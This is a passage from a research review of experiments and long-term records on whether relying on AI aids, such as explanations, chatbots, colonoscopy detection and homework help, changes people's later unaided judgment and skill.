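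Lower confidence also improved the results because the AI was better than the participants at the task. If the AI had been worse than the participants, handing over more cases to it could have made the results worse. An explanation that exposes the limits of a judge's knowledge does not show whether the AI deserves more trust. The judge needs separate evidence for that, such as the AI's record on similar cases with known answers.

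## Performance after the aid is taken away: experiments and long-term records

Few experiments on judging claims or advice have taken the aid away and then tested people on new cases, and most of those that did ran the test within minutes. Records from hospitals, schools and websites cover months or years, but the people in them were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the changes in their performance.

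### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two things that researchers can measure. The epistemic transfer effect compares how well people judge new cases without AI, some time after practising in different ways:

transfer effect = later unaided score after practice A − later unaided score after practice B

The tool-removal cost compares scores with and without the AI among people who have practised in the same way:

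removal cost = score now with the AI − score now without it

Suppose judges who have practised with an AI score 90% with it and 70% without it. This 20-point drop does not show whether they learned anything. They have gained skill if they would have scored 60% unaided without the practice, but lost some if they would have scored 75%. The drop would grow to 25 points if a better AI raised their assisted score to 95%, even though their own skill had not changed.

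The transfer effect is relevant to learning, but its interpretation depends on the comparison group, and Trattner recommends two. One group practises on similar cases without AI, which shows what people would have learned by doing the work themselves. The other spends the same amount of time on an unrelated task. In Trattner's example, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later score 70%, while people who did something unrelated score 60%. A researcher who compared only the first two groups would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the AI taught people nothing. Even with both comparison groups, a researcher would need an equally difficult test at the beginning to show that people fell below their own starting level.

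The later test should also come after a delay; Trattner suggests one to two weeks. The trials of AI tutors and programming help compared groups without AI, but mostly within a single session. Carro and colleagues asked people a second question after a debate, but had no comparison group.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on what people learn from an AI's advice without trying to. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. The questions drew on eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

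For some facts, people were told only whether their answer was right, after they gave it. For others, they also got a one-sentence explanation. For the rest, a simulated AI gave the same kind of explanation but did not tell them whether their answer was right. The AI's help took a different form in each experiment. The table shows how much people improved, roughly as a share of the possible improvement.

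| Help from the AI | Gain with the AI | Gain when told only right or wrong | Gain when also given an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help made people more accurate on the question they were answering. But when the AI recommended a meal, people learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. They learned significantly more when the AI gave only the explanation, and this result held when the researchers repeated that experiment with new participants.

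The likely reason is that people who read only that avocados are high in fat still have to work out which meal that favours. A recommendation lets them skip this step. In the terms of Verification Learning Theory, removing the recommendation made the task harder to copy. Gajos and Mamykina point to a similar result with navigation aids. People who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also had arrows telling them where to turn, but learned more.

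The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were told it could make mistakes. A typical participant finished all 24 questions in six minutes, so the final question came only minutes after the first. Participants learned a reusable fact, which may be easier to pick up than the skill of spotting a weak argument.

People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking gained 0.39 from explanations alone, compared with 0.26 for the others. An aid that leaves judges more to do may therefore be most helpful to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

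### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An explanation that comes with a recommendation can still teach people something if it addresses the mistake they would probably have made. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants chose which of seven types of exercise was best for fictional characters with different goals and abilities.

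The researchers trained a simple model on other people's choices to predict which wrong exercise a layperson would pick. The AI then explained why its recommendation was better than the predicted choice. For a character who wants to lose weight, for example, it might say that running is better than Pilates because running exercises the heart and lungs more. An ordinary explanation would list the advantages of running without mentioning Pilates.

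All participants did five cases alone, then 14 practice cases, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the practice cases. The table gives scores on the last five cases, adjusted for differences on the first five. It also shows how often people accepted the AI's wrong recommendations during practice.

| Help during practice | Accepted wrong recommendations | Right afterwards, without AI |
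|---|---|---|
| None | | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Own answer first, then a contrast with it | 59% | 43% |

People who saw contrasts with a likely mistake did significantly better afterwards than those who saw ordinary explanations. Ordinary explanations produced no significant gain over practising without AI. Contrasts with a likely mistake also seemed to work better than contrasts with a random alternative, but that difference could be due to chance.

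The comparisons with people who had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI, which could make those groups look better. The exclusions should matter less for the comparison between kinds of explanation, which is the more important result.

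The people who learned most were no better at rejecting the AI's mistakes during practice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The experiment made these errors unusually hard to catch, because whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake and contrasted it with an even worse one. Still, an aid can evidently improve people's unaided judgment without helping them reject the AI's mistakes while they use it.

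Participants could not feel the difference. Their sense of competence bore no relation to how much they had learned.

### Conversations about real and fake news

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab are closer to fact-checking. The earlier one, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), asked 80 people whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. A chatbot based on GPT-4o then discussed each item with them, searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%. When they judged four new items without the chatbot straight afterwards, their accuracy was back at about 60%.

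The 30-point drop seems to reflect the removal of the aid and is not evidence of lost skill, because people ended where they had started. They had learned nothing measurable that they could use on the next item. This is not very surprising, since the evidence that exposes one fake story often does not help people judge another. The chatbot was also meant to change people's minds about particular stories, and teaching them to judge for themselves would have required different conversations.

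Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

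The fall came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same. People seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, unless the later fakes were harder. If they had only become more trusting, they should have got better at recognising real news.

It is uncertain whether the chatbot caused this. The unaided items always came at the end of a 40-minute session, so people may have been tired, and more bored by the third session than the first. Nobody in the study judged the news for four weeks without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen anyway. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

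The four items at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people judged them while fresh, two weeks after their last conversation. Accuracy on these items fell by 6.8 points over the month, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study therefore provides no sign that people improved with practice, and only weak evidence that they got worse.

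Rani and colleagues also used an AI model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. People did better on fake items at the start of sessions if their chatbot tended to ask guiding questions, and worse if it tended to give the answer away at the beginning. This fits the result with nutrition facts. But the chatbot adapted to what people said, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

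### Doctors who examine patients with and without AI

The best-known evidence for a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

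Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after an AI system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

A change in the patients might explain the fall in adenoma detection. Zhou notes that the study does not make clear how the later patients came to be examined without AI. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this would tend to raise detection. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. They could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and they did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how many adenomas doctors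 find.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a seasonal change or a longer trend could produce the same pattern. A comparison with centres that went without AI over the same six months would have helped rule this out, but the study included none. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so even if doctors lost skill, there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

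A longer study found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. Without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the system arrived kept a high detection rate, and the weaker doctors showed no significant change. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Three more years of experience should have made the doctors better, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

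AI might even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better independent colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

### Students' exams and homework

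*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, who started using AI at different times. After students started, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished the work 30% faster. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

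These estimates compare score changes among students who had started using AI with those among students who had not, over the same period. This removes fixed differences between students, such as ability, and changes that affected everyone. It does not remove the effects of other changes in a student's life at about the same time. For example, a student who was losing interest in school might start using AI to get homework done, but their exam scores would probably have fallen anyway. If AI did cause the loss, however, one-session trials would greatly underestimate it, because it grew slowly.

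Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effect of AI by comparing two types of problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but the other type requires them to read and adjust a graph on the screen, which was much harder to give to a chatbot.

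Over the next eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. It did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less freedom to use a chatbot. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

Under supervision, students' odds of correctly answering a word problem on a test fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously solved 60% of the word problems, this would mean a drop to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%.

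Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why the results went in opposite directions. AI use is by far the most likely explanation for the rise, since unsupervised students could use a chatbot during the test. But the fall under supervision might have a separate cause. For example, word problems require more reading than graph problems, so a general decline in students' reading could have made word problems harder. The researchers did not observe who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The estimated fall is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

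### Programmers, lawyers and call-centre workers

Among programmers, the link between AI use and skill seems to depend on the user. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

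Users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation on Yao's measure was associated with a rating gain about 6% below average. There was no significant link among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although this could be due to chance.

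One explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit mainly people who use AI to practise better, rather than those who use it to avoid practice. But Yao's measure may partly reflect skill or a choice of easy problems, since either can also lead people to solve problems at the first attempt.

Yao also describes two workplace studies in which people who had used AI did not do worse without it. When an AI assistant at a call centre stopped working, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. Some of that improvement may have come from ordinary experience. The other study, a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, had a comparison group. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly.

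In an experiment by Karny and colleagues, which Trattner summarises, AI help improved people's decisions in a changing situation. The researchers detected neither a gain nor a loss in performance once the help was gone. Using AI therefore does not automatically reduce skill. The best experimental evidence of skill loss comes from trials, such as those in mathematics and programming, where the AI could do the whole task and many people let it.

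### Features that go with retained skill

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has not reliably helped them learn, although research on productive failure suggests it should. It produced no learning about nutrition, and in the exercise experiment it was not significantly better than an ordinary explanation. People who answered first in that experiment also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the same kind of contrast before answering, so users may resist having to answer first.

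Trattner reports a larger test with a delay, in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw an AI's verdict at once, others had to examine evidence and give their own judgment first, and the rest worked from sources without AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. Judging first had no clear advantage over seeing the verdict at once, and the estimate slightly favoured seeing the verdict. The experiment was too imprecise to show that the two were equally good, and it cannot show whether anyone learned because it had no group that skipped the practice.

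Whether people find out that they were wrong seems to matter more. In two conditions of the nutrition experiments, people answered first and then received either feedback with an explanation or the AI's advice. The explanations were equally informative, but people learned about three times as much from the feedback (0.35 against 0.12). Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to a correction than to optional advice, or trust a human expert's explanation more than an AI's. Overseers usually get the AI's advice but no feedback on their own answers.

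Withholding the verdict worked better than asking people to answer first, but only with an AI that was never wrong. The extra thought that helps people learn a true explanation might also help them learn a false one. For example, someone who has to choose a meal using the false claim that soy beans contain little protein may remember that claim better than someone who copies the AI's choice. Showing judges quotations without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, should carry less of this risk.

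Contrasting the right answer with a person's likely mistake has the clearest support from an experiment in which the AI was sometimes wrong, but that support rests on one task and a test straight after practice. The technique also requires someone to know the right answer. If the overseer is right and the AI is wrong, it gives the overseer a tailored argument for abandoning the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this is why people who had answered first still accepted 59% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

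Regular work without AI may also help preserve skills. Trattner cites research on airline pilots whose rarely practised skills declined in automated cockpits, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. Buçinca and colleagues mention accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only when their firm stopped using a system they had relied on for years. But doctors in both of the larger colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations without AI, and detection fell only in the Polish study. Either occasional unaided work is not always enough, or the fall had another cause.
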